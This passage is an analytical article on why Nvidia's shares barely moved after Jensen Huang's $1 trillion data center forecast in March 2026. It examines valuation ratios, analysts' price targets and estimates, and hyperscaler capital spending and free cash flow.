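Nvidia's 1.65% gain on 16 March was ordinary for the stock. Between 20 January and 13 March, the shares moved by an average of 1.9% a day, up or down, according to Stock Alarm's prices. They moved by more than 1.65% on 13 of those 37 trading days. If the forecast had raised or lowered the day's return by one percentage point, that effect would be impossible to distinguish from normal daily movements.

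The forecast also may not have justified a larger move in the shares. It exceeded the average estimate of data center revenue by about $35 billion over three years. Nvidia kept about 55% of its revenue as profit in fiscal 2026, so the additional sales would bring in about $19 billion of profit, or 0.4% of the company's market value. If investors took the forecast to mean only somewhat higher sales until the end of 2027, they had reason to raise the share price by only 0.4%.

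Investors could instead have concluded that Nvidia's profits would be 4% higher than expected in every later year too. The shares should then have risen by about 4%, close to their peak gain during the keynote. The right reaction therefore depended heavily on what the forecast implied about the years after 2027, and Huang gave no figure for those.

The price alone doesn't show whether investors held back because they already expected the $1 trillion or because they didn't believe it. Many people did act on the news, but buyers and sellers roughly balanced each other, so the price barely moved. White noted that trading volume was roughly 18% above its three-month average.

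Huang announced much more than the forecast that day, including the Groq-based chips, the standalone CPUs and several partnerships. The share price reflects investors' reaction to all of it together, on a day when oil was falling and most stocks were rising.

### Was the reaction weaker than at earlier conferences?

Wallstreetcn, citing Dow Jones Market Data, reported that the shares rose 3.12% and 3.15% the day after the March 2024 and March 2025 conferences, so the 2026 reaction was much weaker. Roshan (2026), in *Nvidia stock fails to rally after Huang's speech but analysts remain bullish*, made a similar comparison. The comparison is misleading because the earlier gains came after the conferences had ended, several days after Huang's keynotes.

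On the day of the 2024 keynote, Monday 18 March, the shares rose 0.70% and then slipped 1.42% in after-hours trading (IBKR Campus, 2024). They gained about 1% on Tuesday (Quartz, 2024). The rise of about 3% came on Friday (XTB, *Nvidia gains 3.30% on the wave of new Blackwell chips*, 2024).

Huang gave the 2025 keynote on Tuesday 18 March, and the shares fell, as Teng (2025) reported in *Nvidia shares fall following new AI chip announcements*. Stocks fell generally that day, with the S&P 500 down 1.1% and the Nasdaq composite down 1.7%, according to AP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 3/18/2025* (2025). The 3.15% rise seems to have happened the following Monday, when the shares closed at $121.41, a price listed in StatMuse's *nvidia stock price 2015 to 2025* (2025).

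The table separates the two measures and adds the Washington conference of October 2025.

| Conference | Day of the keynote | First trading day after the conference |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | +0.7% | +3.1% |
| March 2025 | Fell | +3.2% |
| October 2025 | +5.0% | −2% |
| March 2026 | +1.65% | −3.3% |

Investors received the 2026 conference better than the previous two in San Jose if judged by the day of the keynote, but worst of all four conferences if judged by the day after it ended. The keynote day is the better measure of how they received the forecast, because by the following Friday they had four more days of other news to react to. The later measure was badly misleading in October, when it showed a 2% fall for a conference that had sent the shares to a record.

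The October conference is also the most useful comparison, since Huang gave the same kind of forecast there. Nvidia rose 4.98% that day while the S&P 500 gained only 0.2%, according to Briefing.com's *NVIDIA rally pushes major averages to record highs* (2025). The rise added more than $230 billion to Nvidia's market value, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Nvidia's stock market value nears record $5 trillion* (2025), over three times as much as in March. Huang had other news in October too, including seven supercomputers for the US Department of Energy. Still, investors were responding to a bigger surprise, since the October forecast beat analysts' estimates for 2026 by 13%, while the March forecast beat estimates for its three years by about 4%.

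### A stalled stock in a nervous market

Nvidia's share price had changed little in the months before the keynote. Invezz (2026) reported that Friday's price of $180.25 was roughly the same as in early August, while the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, had gained 5.1% since then. Wallstreetcn wrote that the shares had stayed between $180 and $190 since the summer.

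The shares had closed above $200 in late October, and they closed outside that range on 13 of the 38 trading days from 20 January to 13 March, going as low as $171.88 and as high as $195.56. They moved a good deal in both directions but changed little overall. White described $190 as a level that the shares had struggled to get past in 2026, but they closed above it eight times in those weeks.

The highest of those closes, $195.56, came on 25 February, just before Nvidia published its quarterly results. The shares fell 5.5% the next day and another 4.2% the day after, even though Nvidia's revenue forecast for the next quarter was 7% above the average estimate. Investors who had sold despite that forecast were unlikely to buy again because of one that beat estimates by 4%.

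The war with Iran began around the end of that week, when the United States and Israel attacked. Iran responded by nearly stopping traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. AP reported that oil had cost roughly $70 a barrel before the attacks. On the morning of Huang's keynote, American crude passed $102 before falling to $93.50, and that drop helped give the stock market its best day since the war began.

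Expensive oil hurts a chip designer's shares mostly through interest rates. It raises prices across the economy, and the Federal Reserve is reluctant to cut rates while inflation is rising. Traders had come to expect the next cut later than before, and they saw almost no chance of one at that week's meeting. The yield on 10-year US government bonds had risen from 3.97% before the war to 4.22%.

Higher yields make distant profits worth less today, because an investor can earn more by holding bonds in the meantime. At 3.97% a year, $100 due in ten years is worth about $67.75 now. At 4.22% it is worth about $66.15, or 2.4% less. This affects shares of fast-growing companies most, because more of their expected profits lie far in the future. But a few percent is too little to explain why the shares barely moved for months. Investors were probably more worried that the war would cause a recession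 and that companies would then cut their spending.

The timing also limits how much the war can explain. Nvidia's shares closed at $177.19 on 27 February and were 1.7% higher on the eve of the conference, after two weeks of war. The S&P 500 was still only 4% below its record on the day of the keynote. The war did much more damage later in the month. Choe (2026) described in *S&P set for another loss following worst week since Iran War began* how the market kept falling as oil rose, and on 30 March the index was more than 9% below its record.

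Nvidia's shares had fallen a little over 2% in 2026 by 17 March. The S&P 500 had lost 1.9% and the Nasdaq composite 3.3%, so Nvidia had done about as well as the market. That is odd for a company whose revenue had grown 73% year over year in its latest quarter.

### The argument from size

Some analysts thought Nvidia had become too big for its shares to rise quickly. Joshua Buchalter of the investment bank TD Cowen wrote on the day of the keynote that investors who buy chip stocks look for ones that could double. Doubling would bring Nvidia's market value to about $9 trillion. Investors had repeatedly told him that they saw more room for gains in Nvidia's suppliers.

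Comparing Nvidia with two national economies shows how large $9 trillion is, but not that the company can't be worth that much. A company's market value can exceed a large country's output without being absurd, because market value is what investors will pay for the company's profits over all future years, while output is what the country produces in one year.

Buchalter's claim also covers only some investors. It applied to many of them, "at least the ones that talk to semis [semiconductor] analysts", according to a Wall Street Journal column by Dan Gallagher that Low (2026) reposted in *Why Nvidia's Stock Has Flatlined Since Its $1 Trillion Forecast*. These specialists try to beat the market by picking a few big winners, whereas a pension fund that would be happy with 10% a year doesn't need a stock that can double. But if the specialists look elsewhere, Nvidia loses some of the buyers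 who would normally react fastest to good news about chips, which could well affect the share price on a single day.

Discussing Nvidia's sales, Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research wrote that the company was now large enough "to start hitting the law of large numbers".

The law of large numbers is a statistical theorem that the average of many independent results tends toward the expected value as their number increases. Ten tosses of a fair coin may easily produce seven heads, but over 10,000 tosses the share of heads will almost certainly be very close to half. The theorem doesn't imply that big companies grow slowly.

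Investors use the phrase for a simpler observation, that the same percentage growth requires more additional revenue every year. Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026 was $215.9 billion. To grow 50% in each of the next three years, it would have to add $108 billion in the first, $162 billion in the second and $243 billion in the third. At some point its customers won't have that much more to spend.

This is a reasonable expectation, but it isn't certain, and it can't be used to predict when growth will slow. By Goldberg's figures, Nvidia already had over 80% of the market for AI chips. Even if it took all of the rest, its sales would rise by at most a quarter, so almost all further growth has to come from a bigger market.

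Nvidia's own shares are the best evidence that size does not prevent large gains. In the year to mid-March 2026 they rose from a low of $86.62 to a high of $212.19, taking the company's value from about $2.1 trillion to more than $5 trillion. Part of that gain was a recovery from a market slump. But the high was still 78% above the pre-slump price of about $120 in mid-March 2025, when the company was already worth $2.9 trillion.

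### How profits can rise while the price stands still

A company's share price equals its earnings per share multiplied by its price-to-earnings ratio. If a company earns $6 a share and investors pay 30 times earnings, each share costs $180. If earnings then rise by half, to $9 a share, but investors pay only 20 times earnings, the price is still $180.

Something like this happened to Nvidia. The first two rows of the table use earnings over the past 12 months, from Motley Fool Australia's *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) Share Price and News* (2025) and the 2026 version of that page. The other two use analysts' expected earnings, so their ratios are lower and aren't comparable with the first two.

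| Date | Earnings | Price | Earnings per share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March 2025 | Past year | $119.53 | $2.94 | 41 |
| 13 March 2026 | Past year | $180.28 | $4.90 | 37 |
| 30 October 2025 | Expected | about $202 | $6.65 | 30 |
| Late March 2026 | Expected | about $168 | about $8.50 | 19.7 |

Over the year to March 2026, Nvidia's earnings per share rose 67%, but its share price rose only 51% because the price-to-earnings ratio fell by about 10% from 41. If the ratio had stayed at 41, the shares would have been at about $199 when Huang walked on stage.

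The change after October was more dramatic. The October estimate is for fiscal 2027, and the one from late March is for the following 12 months, which is nearly the same period. Expected earnings rose by about 28% between the two dates, yet the price fell by about 17%, because the ratio dropped by a third. (The $8.50 is inferred from the price and the ratio, and the two estimates come from different data providers, so the percentages are approximate.)

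MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange with a news page, reported the 19.7 ratio in late March, citing FactSet. The S&P 500's ratio was 20.3, so investors were paying slightly less for a dollar of Nvidia's expected profit than for a dollar of profit at the average large American company. According to Dow Jones Market Data, Nvidia had been the more expensive of the two since February 2013. Gallagher had already noted the reversal in the days after the keynote.

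MEXC dates the change to 28 February and links it to the war. But that was a Saturday, and Nvidia's shares had fallen over the previous two trading days, after its results. Nvidia's ratio probably slipped below the index's because investors sold Nvidia in particular, and the war then helped to keep it there. The gap was only 3%, small enough for a day or two of ordinary trading to close, and Nvidia's ratio moved above and below the index's during March.

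Buchalter's doubling, to a market value of $9 trillion, would put the shares at about $370. Analysts expected Nvidia to earn $10.69 a share in calendar 2027, so investors would have to pay 35 times those earnings. If they paid only 20 times earnings, Nvidia would have to earn $18.50 a share. Neither was likely soon, but a company that keeps beating estimates could reach that price with smaller increases in both the multiple and earnings.

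### Did the low ratio make the shares cheap?

Many investors would see a price-to-earnings ratio below the S&P 500's as a reason to buy. At 19.7 times earnings, $100 of Nvidia shares represented about $5.10 of expected profit over the next year, compared with $4.90 for the index. Analysts also expected Nvidia's revenue to grow by about 30% in the year after that, much faster than a typical large company's. If they were right, buyers were getting the faster growth without paying extra for it.

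A low ratio is only a bargain if the earnings last, though. Chipmakers have often looked cheapest when their profits were about to fall, because the share price drops before analysts lower their estimates. If Nvidia earned the expected $8.50 a share and its earnings later halved, someone who had paid $168 would have paid about 40 times the lower figure. The likelihood of this depended mostly on Nvidia's customers, and investors already had doubts about how long those companies could keep spending.

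Randewich wrote for Reuters on 30 March that Nvidia's valuation ratio was at its lowest since before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. This suggested that the shares might be a bargain, but one with the risks that had shaken investors' confidence in AI stocks.

Kindig found that Nvidia's price-to-sales ratio was well below its three-year median, while those of its rivals Broadcom and AMD were above theirs. This suggests that the war and interest rates were not the main cause of Nvidia's discount, since they should have hurt all three companies. Kindig attributed the discount to investors expecting Nvidia to lose some of its near-monopoly. Kindig thought they were wrong to mark the shares down for this, but owned Nvidia shares and so had a financial interest in that view.

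Individual investors bought more Nvidia than any other stock in the week to 25 March, according to JPMorgan data cited by MEXC, but there were too few of them to support the price. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that the price-to-earnings ratio was down to 18 in July, its lowest since early 2019, even though analysts had kept raising their profit estimates.

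## What did analysts conclude, and which numbers did they change?

Analysts praised the $1 trillion forecast but changed few of their published numbers because of it. Ten large firms commented in the days after the keynote. All ten told clients to buy the shares, but none appears to have raised its price target. Two other firms, Raymond James and Truist, raised theirs, and the research company Morningstar raised its valuation of the shares by 8%.

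### Ten notes and no higher targets

The firms' ratings of "outperform" and "overweight" both amount to "buy". "Outperform" means that the analyst expects the shares to do better than the market. "Overweight" means that the analyst recommends holding more of the stock than its share of an index.

| Firm | Rating | Target before | Target after | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedbush | Outperform | No change reported | $300 | AI demand is accelerating |
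| Cantor Fitzgerald | Overweight | $300 | $300 | 2027 earnings could be far above estimates |
| JPMorgan | Overweight | $265 | $265 | AI spending will last longer than investors assume |
| Goldman Sachs | Buy | $250 | $250 | Less reason to fear a spending peak in 2026 |
| Wells Fargo | Overweight | $265 | $265 | Orders beat investors' hopes |
| Stifel | Buy | No change reported | $250 | Forecast confirms existing expectations |
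| Bernstein | Outperform | $300 | $300 | Product range is hard to compete with |
| Wolfe Research | Outperform | $275 | $275 | $1 trillion is a minimum |
| Morgan Stanley | Overweight | No change reported | $260 | Most room to beat its own forecast |
| TD Cowen | Buy | No change reported | $235 | Strong AI demand, despite Nvidia's size |

The ten targets average $270, 47% above the closing price on the day of the keynote. The lowest, TD Cowen's, was 28% above it. Many of these ratings and reasons come from the notes quoted in Sherwood News' *Nvidia keeps giving Wall Street everything it wants*. The TD Cowen target comes from AllMind's *TD Cowen reiterates Nvidia stock rating on AI demand outlook*, a short news summary.

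Sources disagree about whether Bernstein raised its price target. *Wall Street analysts update Nvidia stock price*, from the finance site Finbold, reports that Bernstein's Stacy Rasgon raised the target to $300. But dpa-AFX's *Bernstein belässt Nvidia auf 'Outperform'* (2026) reports that Bernstein left the target unchanged. The second account is more believable, because dpa-AFX is a news agency that tracks such notes and Finbold gives no earlier, lower target.

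Two other targets definitely predated the forecast. Cantor Fitzgerald's was already $300 on 12 March, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA's (NVDA) Overweight Rating Reiterated at Cantor Fitzgerald*. Wolfe had raised its target from $250 to $275 in January, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) Price Target Raised to $275.00*.

Simon Leopold of Raymond James made the largest change to his price target, from $291 to $323, while William Stein of Truist went from $283 to $287, according to MEXC's *Nvidia (NVDA) Stock Drops Pre-Market While Wall Street Lifts Price Targets* (2026). Leopold thought the $1 trillion might be conservative. He wrote that AI data center revenue through 2027 could be closer to $1.3 trillion with Rubin Ultra and the Groq-based racks included. Insider Monkey's *Analysts Nudge Their Nvidia (NVDA) Price Targets Higher After GTC* dates the Raymond James increase to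 19 March and adds that Rosenblatt Securities repeated its higher target of $325 four days later.

The other analysts wrote warm notes but left their targets unchanged, in some cases because their models already included the sales that the company was confirming. Goldman's analysts found the forecast consistent with their own estimates, although they thought it well above the market's, according to Wallstreetcn's *Goldman Sachs Quick Commentary on Jensen Huang's GTC Speech* (2026). Bank of America, which kept its target at $300, called the figure broadly in line with an average estimate of about $970 billion (Wallstreetcn's *Wall Street Commentary GTC* (2026)). Dolphin Research wrote that brokers' models already included more than $1 trillion and that brokers wanted firmer detail on orders.

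Timing probably mattered too, since analysts often wait for quarterly results to revise their numbers. Wells Fargo raised its target to $315 on 12 May, about a week before Nvidia's next report, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Wells Fargo raises Nvidia stock price target ahead of earnings*.

### What the targets assume

Analysts usually set a price target by multiplying expected earnings by a price-to-earnings ratio. Bank of America's $300 target was high almost entirely because of the ratio. The Miami Herald reported in May that the bank's analyst, Vivek Arya, was still using a ratio of 28 times calendar 2027 earnings. Dividing $300 by 28 gives expected earnings of $10.71 a share, almost the same as the consensus of $10.69. The target was 64% above the share price because Arya thought the shares deserved a ratio of 28, when investors were paying 17.

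Part of that increase would come with time, because investors usually pay more for next year's profits as they get closer. Asianet Newsable put the average target at $267.54, $84 above the closing price on 16 March. At that close, investors were paying between 21 and 22 times the earnings expected over the following 12 months. If they still paid that ratio a year later, when the year ahead would be roughly calendar 2027, the shares would be at about $230. Growth in profits therefore explains about $47 of the expected gain. The other $37 would require a higher ratio, and the ratio had been falling for months.

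Stein at Truist raised his earnings estimate for calendar 2027 by 13%, from $10.12 a share to $11.48, but his price target by only 1.4%. His estimate of data center revenue for that year rose from $439 billion to $468 billion. If he derives the target from 2027 earnings, he cut the price-to-earnings ratio from 28 to 25 in the same note. At the old ratio, the new earnings estimate would have given a target of about $321.

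(The earnings increase is oddly large. An extra $1.36 on each of 24.3 billion shares is $33 billion of profit, more than the $29 billion he added to data center revenue. He must have changed something else as well, perhaps margins or the sales of other products.)

One of the two analysts who raised their targets expected more profit but put a lower price on each dollar of it. The stock market had been doing the same since October.

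### Morningstar's higher value and slower growth

Morningstar publishes a "fair value", its estimate of what the shares are worth now, instead of a price target, which estimates what investors will pay for them in a year. After the keynote, Morningstar raised its fair value from $240 to $260, citing a better near-term forecast. It did so even though it was also tapering its estimates of long-term growth, which should make a company worth less.

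Analysts commonly estimate a share's value by forecasting the cash the company will produce each year, discounting each amount for time and risk, and adding up the results. Near-term forecasts and long-term growth enter this sum separately and can move it in opposite directions.

A simple example with invented numbers gives the same two values. Suppose a share will bring its owner $8 in the first year and $11 in the second, after which the amount grows by 5.7% a year forever. With a discount rate of 10%, the share is worth:

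$8 / 1.10 + $11 / 1.10² + [$11 × 1.057 / (0.10 − 0.057)] / 1.10² ≈ $240

The last term covers everything from the third year on. Now raise the first two amounts and lower the growth rate.

| | First year | Second year | Growth after that | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old forecast | $8.00 | $11.00 | 5.7% | $240 |
| Better near term only | $8.50 | $12.50 | 5.7% | $272 |
| Slower growth only | $8.00 | $11.00 | 5.5% | $230 |
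| Both changes | $8.50 | $12.50 | 5.5% | $260 |

Morningstar's real model covers more years and uses different rates, but there too the better near-term forecast adds more than the slower growth takes away.

The extra cash in the first two years is worth less than $2 in this example. Nearly all of the gain comes from the later years, because growth now starts from $12.50 instead of $11. The higher valuation therefore depends on Nvidia's profits continuing to grow after 2027. If profits peaked that year, the $1 trillion forecast would add very little to the value of a share, even if Nvidia met it in full.

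Morningstar did not explain why it lowered long-term growth. It may have judged that a company selling more by 2027 has less room to grow afterwards, in which case some of the forecast sales were only brought forward from later years. Its analysts said they had few concerns about the forecast for the next two years, barring an economic catastrophe such as further wars or financial crises. The shares were trading 30% below their fair value estimate of $260.

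### Could Nvidia earn $15 a share in 2027?

C.J. Muse of Cantor Fitzgerald made the boldest estimate, that Nvidia might earn $15 a share in calendar 2027. The closing price of $183 was about 12 times that figure, compared with 17 times the consensus estimate. The shares look very cheap by that measure because Muse's estimate is high, so the low ratio isn't evidence that he is right.

With 24.3 billion shares, earnings of $15 a share would mean about $364 billion of profit, over $100 billion more than the $260 billion implied by the consensus. Nvidia could in principle close that gap through higher profit margins, fewer shares or more sales.

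Higher margins alone could not do it, because a $364 billion profit on the roughly $480 billion of revenue that analysts expected would be a margin of 76%. According to S&P Global, analysts expected the data center business to have a gross margin of 76.3% in fiscal 2027, before research, salaries and tax. Share buybacks could not do it either, because Nvidia would have to retire about 7 billion shares. That would cost around $1.3 trillion at the March price, and Nvidia's free cash flow in fiscal 2026 was $96.6 billion.

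That leaves sales. The next table assumes that earnings per share rise from the consensus estimate in proportion to data center revenue, and that Nvidia's data center revenue for 2025 and 2026 is the $522 billion analysts expected before the keynote. As a check, the method converts Stein's $468 billion into $11.29 a share, close to his own estimate of $11.48.

| Data center revenue, 2025 through 2027 | Left for 2027 | Earnings per share in 2027 | Ratio at $183 |
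|---|---|---|---|
| $965 billion (consensus before the keynote) | $443 billion | $10.69 | 17 |
| $1,000 billion (the forecast and nothing else) | $478 billion | about $11.50 | 16 |
| $1,100 billion (Morgan Stanley) | $578 billion | about $14 | 13 |
| $1,144 billion (what $15 requires) | $622 billion | $15 | 12 |
| $1,300 billion (Raymond James) | $778 billion | about $19 | 10 |

Muse's figure requires about $144 billion more data center revenue than Huang forecast for Blackwell and Rubin. Hopper and a year of standalone CPU sales would supply about $30 billion of that. The rest would have to come from new orders, Groq-based racks, Rubin Ultra and other equipment his forecast excludes.

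Networking probably can't add much to the $1 trillion. Sherwood News reports that, according to analysts, Nvidia clarified that the total already includes the networking equipment and CPUs associated with Blackwell and Rubin. Goldman's summary also describes the total as computing and networking revenue. These accounts are better evidence of what the total covers than the press conference reports, and they suggest that only equipment sold for other systems would be additional.

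So $15 a share is possible without misreading the forecast, and two other firms' revenue estimates are close to or above the level it requires. But suppliers have to deliver the additional systems by the end of 2027, Nvidia has to sell them without giving up margin, and the extra revenue has to come in 2027 rather than 2026. If Nvidia sold $350 billion in 2026 instead of $328 billion, Morgan Stanley's three-year total would imply about $13.40 a share in 2027, not $14.

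Muse seems to have treated $15 more as a possibility than as a forecast. TipRanks reported in the autumn that he had been using $11, and around the start of the conference he expected $12 for 2027, according to AllMind's *‘Only Getting Started’*. His target stayed at $300, which is 27 times $11, 25 times $12 and 20 times $15. If he had expected $15 and kept the ratio at 25, his target would have risen to $375.

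### "More of a floor than a ceiling"

Chris Caso of Wolfe Research said the $1 trillion represented "more of a floor than a ceiling" (Phillips, 2026, in *Wolfe Research*). His main reason was that customers were still signing deals for 2027 in March 2026. He thought even the orders already visible gave "pretty healthy upside" to estimates for 2027.

Rasgon of Bernstein made a similar argument, pointing to the seven quarters still to come and the data center products that Huang had left out. He also called the valuation almost absurd given Nvidia's position. JPMorgan's analysts expected further orders over the next six to nine months, according to *Wall Street re-evaluates AI prospects*, so outsiders could check the argument by about the end of 2026.

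Wolfe also estimated the revenue from products left out of the forecast. According to AllMind's *Wolfe Research reiterates Nvidia stock rating on datacenter upside*, each 10% that customers add to their spending by buying the new products brings in about $50 billion. Wolfe estimated fiscal 2028 earnings at about $12.50 a share in its base case and $14 in its optimistic case, which are 17% and 31% above the $10.69 consensus for calendar 2027. AllMind compares both estimates with a consensus of $8.23, but that figure is for fiscal 2027, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

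In a later note, Wolfe estimated that one Rubin Ultra "pod", a group of connected racks, contains about $150 million of Nvidia equipment. At 200 pods a week, a rate it attributed to Nvidia's management, sales would approach $120 billion a month (AllMind's *Wolfe Research reiterates Nvidia stock rating on agentic AI opportunity*). Four months of sales at that rate would roughly equal the $482 billion of revenue that analysts expected for all of 2027. Wolfe kept its price target at $275, so it evidently did not expect Nvidia to reach that rate soon.

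The word "floor" also implies that the number can't go down. Phillips describes the whole $1 trillion as purchase orders, which would make it fairly solid, but Huang had said that it also included forecasts of demand. Patrick Moorhead, who heads the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy, called it more of a demand projection than a firm revenue forecast, though he thought the direction mattered more. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley wrote that a chip company's view of demand 24 months ahead deserves "a healthy dose of skepticism". He accepted this one because customers have to secure land, power and buildings that far in advance, so they know roughly what they will want.

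That is a good reason to believe in the plans, but a weaker one to believe that customers would stick to them if money became tight, since a company can leave a site half empty. "Floor" is a fair description as long as customers keep spending, which Caso and Rasgon both assumed.

Kunjan Sobhani of Bloomberg Intelligence wrote in a note quoted by Bloomberg that the $1 trillion forecast should ease fears of a fall in sales in 2027, but might also "reset market expectations higher and raise the bar again". Investors who accept $1 trillion as a minimum will price the shares for higher sales, so merely reaching that figure will do less to lift them. If investors come to expect $1.1 trillion and Nvidia sells $1.05 trillion, the company will have beaten Huang's forecast by $50 billion but disappointed its shareholders.

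### How far the estimates moved

If analysts had taken the forecast as real news, they should have raised their fiscal 2028 estimates soon after the keynote. On 27 March, Kindig put the average estimate of Nvidia's revenue for that year at $480 billion, nearly the same as the $482 billion in the Wolfe summary.

The best available figure from before the forecast is the Capital IQ consensus of about $835 billion for fiscal 2027 and 2028 together. Kindig's averages for the same two years add up to $849 billion. The increase of $14 billion, or 1.7%, may only reflect a different set of analysts. It is also at most about a quarter of the $50 billion to $70 billion in upside that Harlan Sur of JPMorgan had calculated.

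Individual analysts did change their forecasts. Stein added $29 billion to the forecast for a single year, and AllMind's *Wolfe Research reiterates Nvidia stock Outperform on GTC update* reports that 33 analysts had recently raised their earnings estimates. Some of them were presumably still responding to February's results. Bank of America waited until mid-May to raise its fiscal 2028 sales and earnings forecasts by about 7%.

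The average price target is also a poor measure of the response. Asianet Newsable reported an average of $267.54 on 17 March, and MEXC reported $274.16 two days later. The first average covers 57 analysts and the second 41, so the 2.5% increase may have nothing to do with analysts changing their targets.

The changes over these two weeks were small compared with the rise over the previous year, when the estimate for fiscal 2028 increased by $186 billion, an average of more than $15 billion a month. Revisions seem to have been fairly ordinary in the weeks around the largest sales forecast in Nvidia's history.

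### What is a buy rating worth when nearly everyone has one?

Of the 57 analysts in Asianet Newsable's count, 54 already rated Nvidia a buy or better, two rated it a hold and one rated it a sell. At most three could have moved to a buy because of the forecast, so investors can learn very little from the ratings about how good the news was.

Analysts had overwhelmingly recommended buying Nvidia for years. In June 2024, Fortune (2024) reported 64 buy ratings, seven holds and one sell. Analysts have been similarly positive about other companies. Sherwood News reported that after SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, at least 17 analysts rated them in a single day and all but one recommended buying, although the company had yet to make a profit.

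Analysts have several reasons to favor "buy" ratings. Their employers may want to arrange a company's next sale of shares or bonds. Executives can be less forthcoming with an analyst who has recommended selling their stock, and clients who own the stock dislike that advice too. The 54 may have been sincere about Nvidia, but many of them would probably have said "buy" about a somewhat worse company too.

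Price targets have the same problem. The average target was 13% above the share price in late October and 46% above it by mid-March, because the shares had fallen while the average target had risen by about 17%. Either Nvidia had become a much better bargain or the targets no longer reflected what investors would pay, and we can't tell which from the size of the gap.

Analysts' estimates of Nvidia's sales, by contrast, have been too low. Early in 2024 they expected revenue of $208 billion in fiscal 2031, according to Kindig. A year before the keynote they expected $343.5 billion, and by 27 March 2026 they expected $757.6 billion. An investor who ignored their enthusiasm in 2024 because analysts are always enthusiastic would have missed a large gain. Nvidia's market value rose from $3 trillion in June 2024, according to Kindig, to about $4.45 trillion on the day of the keynote.

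The estimates have been much more accurate over short periods. In April 2025 analysts expected earnings of $4.60 a share for fiscal 2026, with estimates from $4.22 to $5.83 (S&P Global). Nvidia earned $4.90, by a slightly different accounting measure. One reason is that analysts stay close to what the company tells them. Nvidia had forecast revenue of $78 billion for the quarter ending in April 2026, and in mid-May the average estimate was $78.5 billion, even though Moore had just pointed out that Nvidia consistently exceeds its quarterly forecasts.

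This habit explains both the accuracy and the long run of underestimates. Analysts who wait for the company's numbers will estimate too low as long as its business keeps surprising everyone. Nvidia's had done so for three years because demand for AI chips kept growing faster than anyone had planned for. That record supported Caso and Rasgon when they said estimates for 2027 would have to rise. But the same habit makes analysts slow to lower their estimates in a downturn, when customers cut their orders before the company changes its forecast. The estimates for Nvidia will stay too low only if demand for AI chips continues to grow faster than planned.

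## Will Nvidia's customers keep spending?

Nvidia's largest customers spent far more in 2026 than in 2025, and they plan to spend more again in 2027. But by the autumn this spending took nearly all the cash their businesses generated, and Nvidia was using its own money and credit to support customers who could not pay for everything they wanted. Wallstreetcn traces investors' doubts about AI spending to the end of 2025, soon after Nvidia first reached a market value of $5 trillion.

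The doubt arises because Nvidia's revenue comes mostly from its customers' capital spending, the money they put into long-lived assets such as data centers and the chips in them. A cloud company that has filled a data center with chips can run it for years without buying more. If customers spent as much in 2027 as in 2026, on the same mix of things, Nvidia's revenue from them would not grow, even though they had not cut their budgets.

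A few companies also account for much of that revenue. Huang said in the March keynote that 60% of Nvidia's business came from the top five hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, according to Semafor's *Nvidia expects $1 trillion in chip orders through 2027* (2026). In August, Nvidia said on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that hyperscalers accounted for $49 billion of its $89 billion in data center revenue, or 55%. In practice, more than 55% of this revenue depends on hyperscalers, because the rest includes sales to neoclouds, newer companies that rent out AI chips to customers including hyperscalers.

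Hudson Labs found in Nvidia's August filing that three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue in the first half of the fiscal year. These customers may not be hyperscalers, since Nvidia sells many of its chips to manufacturers that build servers for other companies.

### What the hyperscalers plan to spend

When Huang gave the $1 trillion forecast, four of these companies planned to spend a combined total of more than $640 billion in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracked how the plans changed.

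| Company | January plan for 2026 | October plan | Increase (midpoints) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | up to $30 billion |
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $20 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $20 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $15 billion |

By October the four plans totaled between $720 billion and $740 billion. The top of that range was $5 billion lower than in July because Microsoft cut its plan by that amount. It did so because outside suppliers were late in delivering data center capacity, not because demand was weak. In the third quarter the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

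Nvidia's hyperscale revenue of $49 billion a quarter comes to $196 billion a year. Kress said in August that the top five hyperscalers would spend nearly $800 billion in 2026, so Nvidia was getting about a quarter of their spending. If that share held, every $100 billion the hyperscalers cut from their plans would reduce Nvidia's revenue by about $25 billion.

The companies haven't given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion, an increase of about 37%. Kress's figure for the top five was $1.3 trillion, an increase of more than 60%. For both figures to be right, the fifth company would have to spend $300 billion by itself, which isn't plausible, so Nvidia was counting on a much bigger year than Fitzgerald was.

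### Less cash left over

Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in from its operations minus its capital spending. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies had a combined $62 billion over the 12 months to September 2026, down 70% from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they brought in.

Amazon has gone furthest into negative free cash flow. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's free cash flow fell from plus $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Google's third-quarter shortfall of $9.1 billion looks slightly worse than it was because it includes a fine paid to the European Commission and inventory bought for systems Google sells.

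Raising the four companies' annual spending from about $730 billion to $1 trillion would take another $270 billion, more than four times their remaining free cash flow. They would have to bring in much more from their businesses or borrow most of the difference. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts, "We can fund this plan." He may well be right, since these are some of the most profitable companies in the world. But although they could pay for the buildout from spare cash in 2025, they will probably need to borrow for it in 2027.

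They have also made commitments that are hard to cancel. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not started. In February, *What AI bubble?* (Gerut, 2026) cited a Moody's report that counted $662 billion of future data center leases that the big technology companies had not yet put on their balance sheets. These commitments make a sudden stop in building less likely. But if AI revenue disappoints, they will also leave the companies with less spending they can cut, and chips not yet ordered would be among the easier cuts.

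### Windsor's argument: better chips, lower prices

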